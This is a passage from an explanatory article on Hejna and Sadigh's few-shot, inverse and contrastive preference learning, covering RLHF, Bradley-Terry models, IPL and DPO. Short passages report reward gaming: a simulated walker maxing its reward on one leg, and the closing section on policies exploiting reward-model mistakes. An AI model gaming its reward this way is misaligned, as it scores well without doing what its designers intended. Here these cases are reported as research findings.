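# Few-shot, inverse and contrastive preference learning: Joey Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh's work on learning from human feedback

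## How policies are trained from human comparisons, and what the standard method assumes

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward that scores what it did, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a good formula for the reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the formula with people's judgements. Usually a person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one, and the training procedure infers what the program should do from many of these choices. Much of the early work used simulated robots and video games, and AI companies later adopted the technique to train chatbots.

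Between 2022 and 2024, Joey Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford University published three methods that each change part of the usual procedure. The two were the only authors of *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Conference on Robot Learning, 2022) and *Inverse Preference Learning* (NeurIPS, 2023). *Contrastive Preference Learning*, a 2023 preprint published at ICLR in 2024, has five further authors, Rafael Rafailov, Harshit Sikchi, Chelsea Finn, Scott Niekum and W. Bradley Knox. Sadigh is an associate professor of computer science and leads the Intelligent and Interactive Autonomous Systems Group (ILIAD), where Hejna did this work as a doctoral student. According to the group's *People* page, he then went to Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, and Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists him in its research team.

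### States, actions and value in one task

When a robot arm has to close a door, the state $s$ at each time step consists of the positions of the arm's joints and gripper and the angle of the door. The arm takes an action $a$, such as moving the gripper a few centimetres, which leads to a new state. The policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. In all the work here, the policy is a neural network. Each step also has a reward $r(s,a)$. In this example, the reward is 1 on the step that shuts the door and ends the attempt, and 0 on every other step.

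A discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return is the discounted sum of everything still to come:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, shutting the door on the third step from now gives a return of $0.9^2 = 0.81$, while shutting it on the tenth gives about 0.39. A policy that maximises the return will therefore shut the door quickly.

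Three further quantities describe how good a situation or a choice is. The value function $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the arm follows the policy. The Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the arm first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. The advantage is the difference, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Suppose the policy always pushes the door straight shut, and the door is three pushes from closing. Then $V = 0.81$. Pushing now is what the policy would do anyway, so its Q-value is also 0.81 and its advantage is 0. If the gripper idles for one step instead, the door is still three pushes away afterwards, so the Q-value is $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$ and the advantage is $-0.081$, which is the return lost by wasting a step. This policy is optimal, so no action has a positive advantage, but under a worse policy some actions could.

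The idling calculation used the Bellman equation, which ties the reward to the Q-function:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible next states. Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a Q-function by adjusting it until the two sides of the equation match.

The reward in this example is easy to write but hard to learn from. An arm that moves at random may never shut the door, and then every reward it receives is zero. Hejna and Sadigh make the same point about opening a door in their few-shot paper. The usual remedy is a denser reward that also gives credit for the door's angle and the gripper's distance to the handle, but then a designer has to combine several aims into one number, and the policy may score well without doing what the designer wanted. For example, in *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021)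 trained a simulated two-legged walker on the benchmark's own hand-written reward, and it reached the maximum score while walking on only one leg.

### The two-phase method

The standard method for learning from comparisons with deep neural networks comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. Earlier researchers had fitted rewards to people's comparisons, but mostly on small problems or with hand-picked features. The 2017 paper made the approach work on Atari games and on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom.

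The standard method begins by collecting comparisons. The policy acts in its environment, and the software cuts short sequences of states and actions, called segments ($\sigma$), out of the record. A person watches two segments as clips of one to two seconds and answers a query: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or it is impossible to say. The software discards answers of the last kind. Christiano and colleagues train several reward networks and show people the pairs on which the networks' predictions differ most. They call this a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

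The first phase of learning fits a reward network $\hat r$ to the answers. Nobody has told the network what any step is worth, so it needs a formula that connects rewards to choices. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons, supplies one:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

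The left side is the probability that the person prefers segment 1. Each sum on the right is a partial return, the total reward within one segment. If the network gives segment 1 a partial return of 2 and segment 2 a partial return of 1, the probability is $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 7.39/10.11$, or about 0.73. Chess rating systems similarly predict who wins from the gap between two players' ratings.

Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss. When the person prefers one segment, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that answer. If the person preferred segment 1, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31. If the person preferred segment 2, it is $-\ln 0.27$, about 1.31, and the update raises the predicted rewards along segment 2 and lowers them along segment 1. A single answer does not show which moment in a segment decided the preference, so the network can only learn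 that from many comparisons.

The formula depends only on the difference between the partial returns, so totals of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. Adding a constant to the reward at every step therefore changes no prediction when the segments are equally long, and comparisons alone cannot determine the overall level of the reward. Christiano and colleagues deal with this by normalizing the learned rewards to an average of zero. Their formula also leaves out the discount factor, which amounts to assuming that people do not care when within a clip something good happens. *Contrastive Preference Learning* includes the discount factor in the partial return, though this makes little difference over a clip of a second or two.

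People also make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better, but under the formula alone, the chance of error approaches zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that the person answers at random 10% of the time.

In the second phase, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, using $\hat r$ in place of the missing reward. In the 2017 paper the two phases overlap: as the policy improves, it produces new clips, people compare them, and the reward network is updated again. In offline learning, which both *Inverse Preference Learning* and *Contrastive Preference Learning* address, the phases run one after the other because the comparisons and recorded behaviour are fixed from the start. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons gathered at the beginning of training, the reward network captured just part of the true reward. On the game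 Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. This result suggests a risk for offline learning but doesn't directly test it, since their policy kept reaching new situations, while most offline algorithms try to stay close to the recorded data.

### How many answers the method needs

In the robotics and game experiments with real people, contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer a query, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. With 700 human answers per task, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward across the simulated robotics tasks. The method did less well on Atari, where results with 5,500 human answers ranged from beating ordinary reinforcement learning on the driving game Enduro to failing to finish the first level of Qbert. Each result with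 human answers comes from a single training run.

PEBBLE, from Lee, Smith and Abbeel at Berkeley, was designed to learn more from each answer. Before anyone answers a query, the policy explores on its own, with a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so the first clips show behavior worth comparing instead of random twitching. PEBBLE also uses Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that can learn from old experience as well as new. Stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward network changes, so PEBBLE recalculates all of them after each update. On three simulated walking and running tasks, 1,400 answers from a program were enough to match SAC trained on the true reward. The paper's reimplementation of the 2017 method used a different algorithm and, even with 2,100 answers, did not match that algorithm trained on the true reward.

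| Method | Task | Who answered | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robotics | People | 700 |
| Christiano and colleagues | Atari games | People | 5,500 |
| Christiano and colleagues | Backflips by a one-legged robot | The authors | 900 |
| PEBBLE | Simulated walking and running | A program | 1,400 |
| PEBBLE | Backflip by a one-legged robot | The authors | 50 |
| PEBBLE | A four-legged robot waving a leg | The authors | 200 |
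| PEBBLE | Opening a drawer | A program | 25,000 |

The two backflip rows suggest a large improvement, but neither paper scores the flips, so readers can judge them only from the videos. The figure in the last row motivated Hejna and Sadigh. It comes from their few-shot paper, which adds that some manipulation tasks took up to 50,000 queries. At three to five seconds per answer, one person would need roughly 21 to 35 hours to give the 25,000 answers needed to teach a robot to open one drawer.

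### Synthetic labels and benchmarks

A program answered those 25,000 queries instead of a person. It added up the task's true reward over each segment and chose the segment with the larger total. These synthetic labels are free and immediate, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times. They require a task with a known reward, which researchers can also use to evaluate the finished policy. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) cites objective evaluation and faster experiments as reasons for using synthetic labels, and Lee and colleagues give similar reasons.

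Experiments with synthetic labels seem to slightly underestimate how many queries people would need to answer, at least on tasks like those Christiano and colleagues tested. In their robotics tasks, a human answer was between half as useful as a synthetic one and equally useful. The exception was a four-legged robot, where human answers worked clearly better, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. On most of the Atari games, human answers did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse.

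A second problem would remain even with more data. A program that labels comparisons by total reward uses partial return because its author wrote it that way. Experiments with these labels can show whether a method handles such preferences, but not whether people judge by partial return.

Much of the evidence for the three methods comes from simulated benchmarks. Meta-World tests whether a robot arm can learn tasks such as opening a drawer, closing a window or pushing a block. D4RL tests whether offline algorithms can learn a good policy from fixed datasets of uneven quality. Robomimic tests whether a robot arm can learn manipulation tasks from recordings of human operators of varying skill.

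### Four assumptions

The two-phase method builds in four assumptions, and Hejna, Sadigh and their co-authors challenge each of them in at least one of the papers.

1. Each task is learned from scratch. PEBBLE begins every new task with an untrained reward network, even if the robot has already mastered ten similar ones. Few-Shot Preference Learning starts from a reward network trained on earlier tasks.

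2. A separate reward network is needed. With it, a typical system trains up to four networks: the reward, one or two Q-functions and the policy. Errors in the first can spread to the rest. Inverse Preference Learning recovers the reward from the Q-function instead, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), published in the same year, does without a separate reward model for language models.

3. People judge segments by partial return. The Bradley-Terry formula needs some score for each segment, and the total reward is only one candidate. Hejna and colleagues call this choice flawed and use regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour.

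4. A reinforcement learning phase must follow. This phase is often the most temperamental part of the system, because the algorithm has to work out which of many earlier actions earned a later reward, and its estimates can be noisy or unstable. Contrastive Preference Learning trains the policy directly on the comparisons, as an ordinary supervised learning problem.

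## Few-shot preference learning: using earlier tasks to ask people fewer questions

PEBBLE starts every new task with an untrained reward network, which has to learn everything from people's answers. Much of what it learns isn't specific to the task. For example, a robot arm usually has to reach a handle first, whether it is opening a drawer or closing a window. In their 2022 paper, Hejna and Sadigh train the reward network on earlier tasks, so that people mainly need to teach it what is new. Many earlier attempts to ask fewer questions instead looked for more informative ones, often by restricting the reward to formulas too simple for complex robot tasks.

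The method requires all tasks to have the same state and action spaces, which in practice usually means the same robot with the same sensors and controls. The reward and the way objects move can differ between tasks.

### Pre-training on earlier tasks

The first step is to build a set of comparisons for each earlier task. Synthetic labels are enough if the task has a known reward. If it only has a trained policy, Hejna and Sadigh suggest counting that policy's behaviour as better than that of policies for other tasks. Their experiments all use known rewards. For Meta-World, they record a scripted expert on the task, experts on other versions of it, experts on unrelated tasks and some random actions, so the comparisons cover good and bad behaviour.

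The next step is to train the reward network on these comparisons, but pooling them across tasks can fail. Suppose an arm must reach a target that its observations don't include. A segment where the arm moves left is better when the target is on the left and worse when it is on the right. A network trained on both tasks at once would give each answer a probability near 0.5.

Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), a 2017 method by Finn, Abbeel and Levine, looks for starting weights that a little further training can turn into a good network for any one of the tasks. For each earlier task $i$, with comparisons $\mathcal{D}_i$, the inner update takes a trial step from the current starting weights $\psi$:

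$$\psi_i' = \psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}(\psi, \mathcal{D}_i)$$

The outer update then changes the starting weights themselves:

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta \nabla_\psi \sum_i \mathcal{L}(\psi_i', \mathcal{D}_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the comparisons, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The outer update uses the loss after the trial step, so the starting weights don't need to predict well before adaptation. In the experiments, each trial step uses 32 comparisons, and another 32 are used to measure the loss afterward.

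Hejna and Sadigh don't compare MAML with ordinary pre-training on pooled comparisons, so their results are clearer evidence for pre-training in general than for MAML in particular.

### Learning a new task

As the policy acts on a new task, the software pauses at regular intervals to ask a batch of queries. The first batch is random. After that, the software picks the pairs on which the predictions of an ensemble of three reward networks have the largest standard deviation. If the networks give the first segment probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 of being preferred, either answer will show that at least one of them is badly wrong. If all three give 0.5, the standard deviation is zero and the pair ranks last, even though each network rates the segments as equally likely to be preferred. This selection clearly helped on the drawer-opening task, but on some others it did no better than random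 choice.

After each batch, the software resets the reward networks to their pre-trained weights and adapts them again, using every answer collected so far. It takes up to 40 adaptation steps, stopping once the network predicts 95% of the answers correctly. If 40 steps aren't enough to reach 95%, it trains the network further with Adam, a standard optimiser. As in PEBBLE, it then relabels stored experience with the new rewards, and SAC trains the policy on the relabelled experience.

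The reset matters because MAML only prepares the starting weights to adapt in a few steps, and training on the first few batches moves the network away from them. The early answers also compare clumsy behaviour, and a network that keeps training from the weights it learned on them may adapt poorly when the policy improves and the comparisons change.

A baseline called Init tests this. It starts from the same pre-trained weights but never resets to them, and instead keeps training with Adam after each batch. On Meta-World, Init generally did better than PEBBLE and worse than the full method. This suggests that pre-training and resetting both help, but Init also doesn't use MAML's learned step sizes, so resetting may not explain the whole gap between Init and the full method.

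### The saving on Meta-World and its cost

For the main test, Hejna and Sadigh pre-trained on ten Meta-World tasks and evaluated on six others, with a program answering the queries. They set each budget at a twentieth of the maximum that PEBBLE had used:

| New task | Queries |
|---|---|
| Window Close | 200 |
| Door Close | 200 |
| Door Unlock | 500 |
| Button Press | 500 |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 |
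| Sweep Into | 2,500 |

Across five runs per task, the few-shot method eventually matched SAC trained on the true reward on every task except Button Press. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the same small numbers of queries. With twenty times as many, PEBBLE performed about as well as the few-shot method or slightly worse. These PEBBLE runs left out its initial exploration phase, which Hejna and Sadigh say makes little difference on robot-arm tasks. On three of the six tasks, the few-shot method did nearly as well with half as many queries.

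The idea also worked on a task with no goal position, in which a simulated cheetah had to run at 1.5 metres per second. After pre-training on ten other speeds, the few-shot method needed about 100 queries, while PEBBLE performed far worse with 1,000.

Pre-training used far more labels than it saved on the new tasks. It covered ten Meta-World tasks, each with 25 variations and 6,000 queries per variation, for a total of 1.5 million synthetic labels. The six new tasks together used 4,900 queries instead of 98,000, or about 15,500 fewer per task. If all labels count equally, the method would reduce the total number needed only after nearly 100 new tasks.

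That comparison is too harsh if a program can produce the labels without human help, but a program can do this only for tasks that already have a reward formula or a trained policy. People would need roughly 1,250 to 2,100 hours to answer the 1.5 million queries at three to five seconds each.

A later experiment suggests that the method performs poorly with far less pre-training data. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) pre-trained it on 100 human labels for each of two or three earlier tasks and gave it another 100 on the new task, and it performed poorly throughout. They describe the original as relying on roughly ten thousand pre-training labels, but the 2022 paper's own figures imply 150 times as many. Their test therefore cut the pre-training data by a factor of at least 5,000. It also gave each new task half of the smallest Meta-World budget above. Nobody seems to have tested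 the method with amounts of data between these extremes.

### Tests with people

In the main human experiment, a single expert user, familiar with both preference learning and the benchmarks, trained policies on four simulated tasks. Two simple tasks involved moving a point (Point Mass) or a two-jointed arm (Reacher) to a hidden target. Each method had two runs per task, and the user trained the four policies for each task side by side.

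| Task | Queries per policy | Time to answer all queries |
|---|---|---|
| Point Mass | 36 | about 22 minutes |
| Reacher | 48 | about 28 minutes |
| Window Close | 64 | about 45 minutes |
| Door Close | 100 | about 1 hour |

The times include waiting for the policies to train. The few-shot method earned more reward than PEBBLE on the two simple tasks and did better on Window Close, where PEBBLE failed completely.

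PEBBLE made real progress on Door Close. An arm can shut the door by slamming into it, but the pre-trained reward encouraged the policy to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh cite this as a case where pre-training constrained the reward too much. Many people would prefer a robot that doesn't slam doors, but here that preference came from the earlier tasks and not from the user. Hejna and Sadigh also expect that training a reward network from scratch would work better on a task very unlike the earlier ones.

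The experiment also showed that when queries were chosen by disagreement, the pairs the ensemble disagreed on often looked identical to a person. For example, two segments might differ only slightly in the positions of the arm's joints. Synthetic labels hide this problem because a program can always compare the segments' total rewards. Hejna and Sadigh let the user skip queries, though skipped queries still counted towards the budget. They also chose the first half of the Meta-World queries at random and trained the policies for longer between batches.

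Pre-training made the questions easier to answer on the two Meta-World tasks. The user skipped fewer queries than with PEBBLE, and their answers matched the true reward more often. A policy that already moves towards the right object gives people more to compare. Near the end of Window Close, one few-shot query showed a closed window and an open one, while PEBBLE's query at the same point showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart.

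A second experiment compared four users on Reacher, each giving 48 preferences per policy. The few-shot method did better than PEBBLE for all four. Its performance began to decline when a user's answers agreed with the true reward less than about 75% of the time. With only four users, that threshold is a rough guide. All four were also familiar with robot learning.

Small human tests are common in this field. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) surveyed 45 preference-learning studies and found that fewer than half had tested their methods on anyone other than their own authors.

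Some queries would be hard even with better clips, because each attempt is better in a different way. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot putting toast on a plate. In one attempt, it uses its gripper fingers instead of the spatula, and in another, it uses the spatula but drops the toast, so it isn't obvious which is better overall. Torne and colleagues let people name separate criteria, such as speed or carefulness, and compare the attempts on each. On four real-robot tasks, their method beat the next-best one by 38 percentage points on average. Each label also took about half as long, because people watched each pair once and answered several questions about it.

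### The Franka robot

The last experiment used a real Franka Panda arm, which had to reach a hidden target or push a block to one. Hejna and Sadigh trained the policies in simulation, using synthetic labels rather than human answers, and then ran them on the robot to test whether they transfer to a real arm. The table gives the mean final distance from the target.

| Task | Few-shot | PEBBLE | Paper's success threshold |
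|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, first target | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Reach, second target | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Push, first target | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm | 5 cm |
| Push, second target | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm | 5 cm |

The few-shot policies came closer to all four targets, but their average distance from each target still fell short of the paper's own threshold for success. On the first pushing target, the 5 cm wide block ended up nearly four block-widths away on average, with a spread of 17.5 cm around that mean.

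### Later ways to pre-train a reward

Later researchers also pre-trained the reward, but looked for data that was easier to collect. Muslimani and Taylor use 50,000 steps of random behaviour and label every step with the lowest possible reward. Some of these labels are wrong, but the errors are small because random behaviour rarely achieves much. They added this step to four preference-learning algorithms and tested each on nine simulated tasks. It significantly improved results in 23 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and never significantly worsened them. In a study with 16 people, who gave 40 or 48 answers per policy, it also beat PEBBLE on two simple control tasks. This pre-training only gives the network examples of bad behaviour, so people still have to show what the task is.

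PrefO2O needs no human answers on the new task. It matches pairs of segments from the new task to similar pairs from earlier tasks and copies the labels from those earlier pairs. Wang and colleagues report that in simulation, with 100 human labels per earlier task, this matched or beat training on labels from the new task's true reward.

The largest recent reward models learn from videos of many robots and tasks, and they take a written instruction describing the task. This instruction provides much of the information that the few-shot method had to get from people's comparisons, such as whether the goal was to open the window or close it.

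Two such models appeared in early 2026. For *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained one on 45,000 scored episodes, most of them labelled automatically. For example, they created failures by pairing a video of a success with an instruction for a different task. In reinforcement learning on a real robot, the model narrowed but didn't close the gap to rewards given by people.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained the reward model in *Robometer* on over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. They built comparisons without asking people for new labels, for instance by pairing successes with failures or normal videos with partly rewound ones. With the model's rewards, a robot policy improved from 20% to 85% success on one task within 45 minutes, and people only had to reset the scene.

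Robometer also gives some support to the idea behind the few-shot paper. After its developers fine-tuned it on 11,000 trajectories from a new dataset, its rankings of good and bad attempts had a correlation of 0.80 with the correct order. Training the underlying general vision-language model in the same way gave only 0.10. This was ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that a pre-trained reward can be a much better starting point even without MAML.

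These models need few or no comparisons for a new task, but they still make some judgements poorly. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 reward models and general AI models on 1,117 real-robot videos. The best were good at picking the most complete of several attempts, but none reliably detected when a robot lost progress. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the strongest, detected only 24% of these losses when shown the frames in order. Placing an object in the wrong spot was especially hard to detect, because it looks like progress unless the model checks the instruction.

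A small number of human comparisons can help correct such errors. In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model propose several reward sequences for each recorded attempt by a humanoid robot. They then trained a reusable reward model on the proposals that best matched 100 human comparisons. After two rounds of training with this reward, the robot's success rate on three manipulation tasks approached 100%. The 100 comparisons were a small part of the human work, since people also recorded two hours of demonstrations for each task.

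## Inverse Preference Learning: training without a reward network

Few-Shot Preference Learning reduces the number of human comparisons needed to adapt a reward network, but errors in that network still affect the policy. Hejna and Sadigh's 2023 method, Inverse Preference Learning (IPL), removes the network. It trains a Q-function on the comparisons and calculates the reward from that function. They designed IPL mainly for offline learning.

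### Recovering the reward from the Q-function

Solving the Bellman equation for the reward gives what Hejna and Sadigh call the inverse Bellman operator:

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

If an action has a Q-value of 5, the discount factor is 0.9 and the next state has a value of 4, the reward must be $5 - 0.9 \times 4 = 1.4$.

For a fixed policy, the Q-function determines the reward, and as long as $\gamma$ is below 1, the reward also determines the Q-function. A system that has learned one therefore doesn't need a second network for the other. Garg and colleagues used this relationship in 2021 to learn from demonstrations, and Hejna and Sadigh apply it to comparisons.

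Hejna and Sadigh put the implied reward $r_Q$ into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward network's output, which gives a predicted probability $P_Q$ for each answer. The cross-entropy loss is the same, but it now trains the Q-function. IPL still scores each segment by its partial return, following the standard assumption that people judge segments this way.

### Why the loss needs a penalty

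This loss fails on its own because comparisons of equally long segments don't determine the overall level of the reward, and the Q-function depends on that level. Adding 1 to the reward at every step raises every Q-value by $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ when $\gamma = 0.9$, and by 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

A two-phase method can normalise its learned rewards before the policy uses them. In IPL, the implied reward and the Q-function change together, so both can keep growing and training may never settle. Hejna and Sadigh therefore add a penalty on the squared implied rewards:

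$$\mathcal{L}(Q) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_Q[\sigma^{\text{preferred}} \succ \sigma^{\text{other}}]\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_Q(s,a)^2\right]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Among rewards that fit the answers equally well, the penalty favours those closest to zero. It also discourages rewards that change sharply when the action changes slightly.

The choice of reward level can cause problems when an attempt can end early. If a simulated robot's attempt ends when it falls over, for example, a higher reward at every step makes staying upright more worthwhile. The penalty then influences a trade-off that people's answers didn't settle.

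### The training loop and its guarantee

IPL can be combined with many reinforcement learning algorithms. The main experiments use Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), an offline algorithm that never has to evaluate actions missing from the data. Each training step makes three updates:

1. The Q-function moves to reduce the loss on a small batch of comparisons. The penalty also covers a batch of recorded steps that nobody has labelled.
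2. The value function moves towards the Q-values of the recorded actions. An error counts 0.7 when the Q-value is above the current estimate and 0.3 when it is below, so the estimate settles nearer to the better actions in the data.
3. The policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a higher advantage. On the walking tasks the weight is $e^{3A}$, so an action with an advantage of 0.5 counts about 4.5 times as much as an average one, and an action with an advantage of −0.5 counts about 0.2 times as much.

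The new value function changes the implied rewards, so the next update adjusts the Q-function again. In this version, the policy does not affect the other two updates, so it could be trained at the end.

Hejna and Sadigh prove that IPL converges to the optimal policy for the reward that minimises the penalised loss, provided two conditions hold. The underlying algorithm must find the optimal policy when given a reward, and the penalised loss must be strictly convex, so that only one reward minimises it. The Q-function then fits the same reward in every round while the policy improves until it is optimal.

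The proof covers tabular problems, which are small enough to store a separate value for every state and action. The squared penalty makes the loss strictly convex for these problems if it applies to every entry in the table. The experiments use neural networks and penalise only the recorded data, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Even for tabular problems, the theorem only guarantees the policy that a two-phase method with the same penalty would find, which may not be the one people want.

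### Tests on human preferences

The main test uses eight datasets with real human comparisons, which Kim and colleagues had used to test their Preference Transformer. That method trains a large transformer to judge each step based on what came before. The closest comparison is with P-IQL (labeled MR in the paper), which fits an ordinary reward network and then runs IQL with the same settings as IPL.

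In the table, a score of 100 means roughly expert performance for the two walking robots, Hopper and Walker, and a perfect success rate for the robot arm. Each P-IQL and IPL score is an average over five runs.

| Dataset | Human queries | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | IPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 500 | 70.2 | 84.5 | 73.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 100 | 103.0 | 69.0 | 74.5 |
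| Walker, medium-replay | 500 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 59.9 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 100 | 109.1 | 110.1 | 108.5 |
| Lift a cube, skilled operators | 100 | 98.8 | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Lift a cube, mixed operators | 500 | 90.0 | 86.8 | 87.2 |
| Move a can, skilled operators | 100 | 76.4 | 69.7 | 74.8 |
| Move a can, mixed operators | 500 | 53.6 | 50.5 | 57.6 |

Hejna and Sadigh say IPL matches or beats P-IQL on six of the eight datasets. IPL's average score was higher on two of those six and 0.6 to 2.8 points lower on the other four. On the remaining two datasets, Hopper medium-expert and Walker medium-replay, it scored 28 and 9 points lower. Across all eight, P-IQL averages 83.7 and IPL 79.2.

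IPL beat Preference Transformer on five datasets, but the comparison is uneven. Hejna and Sadigh trained IPL and P-IQL on random shorter stretches of each segment, a technique that doesn't suit Preference Transformer, which needs the whole history. Without this technique, IPL would have beaten Preference Transformer's published scores on only two datasets.

The tuning of a baseline can also matter more than the choice of method. On Hopper medium-replay, the version of P-IQL that Kim and colleagues reported scored 11.6, while Hejna and Sadigh's scored 70.2. Hejna and Sadigh attribute the difference to careful tuning of the reward network and the shorter segments. IPL beats their tuned baseline by 3 points on this dataset, compared with 62 points for the version Kim and colleagues reported.

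The paper also presents IPL as more consistent, with an average standard deviation across runs of 4.8, compared with 8.2 for P-IQL. Almost all of the difference comes from Hopper medium-replay, where P-IQL's standard deviation is 35. On the other seven datasets, the averages are about 4.5 for IPL and 4.4 for P-IQL.

The evidence for the penalty is much stronger. Without it, IPL did worse on all eight datasets. Its score fell from 73.6 to 10.4 on Hopper medium-replay and from 57.6 to 13.8 on the can task with mixed operators.

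### Size, tuning and more data

IPL has about 279,000 parameters, compared with 348,000 for P-IQL and 2.9 million for Preference Transformer. Removing the reward network therefore makes IPL about 20% smaller than P-IQL, the ordinary two-phase method.

Hejna and Sadigh also compared IPL with P-IQL on four Meta-World tasks, using about 14,000 parameters for each method. With 500 queries, IPL opened a drawer in 90% of attempts and P-IQL in 13%. IPL also did better at sweeping an object into a hole, but P-IQL did better at pressing a button, regardless of the number of queries. The methods usually performed similarly at sliding a plate.

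IPL also needs less tuning in one respect, because it has no reward network whose size and training length must be chosen. P-IQL can do badly if it stops training its reward network too early or too late. However, IPL's performance often peaked before the end of training, so the stopping point still matters. Hejna and Sadigh suggest this happens because the implied reward keeps changing while the policy learns from it, and call this a core limitation.

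Hejna and Sadigh then tested both methods with full-sized networks on five Meta-World tasks, using 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 synthetic queries. IPL had the higher average success rate in 11 of the 20 combinations of task and query count, including all four on an assembly task where neither method exceeded 6%. With 4,000 queries, IPL led 90% to 78% on pressing a button and trailed 66% to 71% on sweeping. These scores come from the best point on each method's learning curve, so both would probably do somewhat worse in practice.

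The experiments show that a policy can learn from comparisons without a separate reward network, usually with little loss in performance, but not that removing the network improves the policy.

### DPO as the one-step case

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) applies a similar idea to language models. The model receives a prompt $x$ and writes a response $y$. If the whole response counts as one action, there is no next state, and the inverse Bellman operator reduces to $r = Q$.

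DPO also replaces the Q-function with the policy. When developers train language models with RLHF, they usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is typically the model before preference training. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

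$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can calculate it in practice. But both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is:

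$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Suppose the reference model gives each response a probability of 10%, and training changes these to 20% and 5%. With $\beta = 1$, the difference inside the sigmoid is $\log 2 - \log 0.5 = \log 4$, so the predicted chance that the person prefers the first response is 80%.

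Hejna and Sadigh show that a version of IPL is identical to DPO under these conditions. Robot comparisons rarely meet them, since the segments last many steps and often start in different states. DPO also doesn't need IPL's squared penalty, because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so it can't raise them all at once. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) draws this contrast and cites IPL's collapse on Hopper medium-replay as evidence that a network without this limit needs an explicit constraint.

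Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) treated each token as an action and the text so far as the state. They showed that the DPO loss still applies and that the model's raw scores for the next token then act as a Q-function. The same scores determine the value function and the policy, so DPO doesn't need IPL's alternating updates.

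This gives every token its own implied reward, even though people only compare whole responses. In one example, the researchers changed a correct summary of a job offer so that it gave the wrong salary and the wrong kind of position. The implied rewards picked out both errors. This is encouraging, but they checked it only by inspecting examples.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

A policy trained against a reward model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained a second reward model on its labels, and optimised against the second model. Raising the second model's score too far could lower the gold score.

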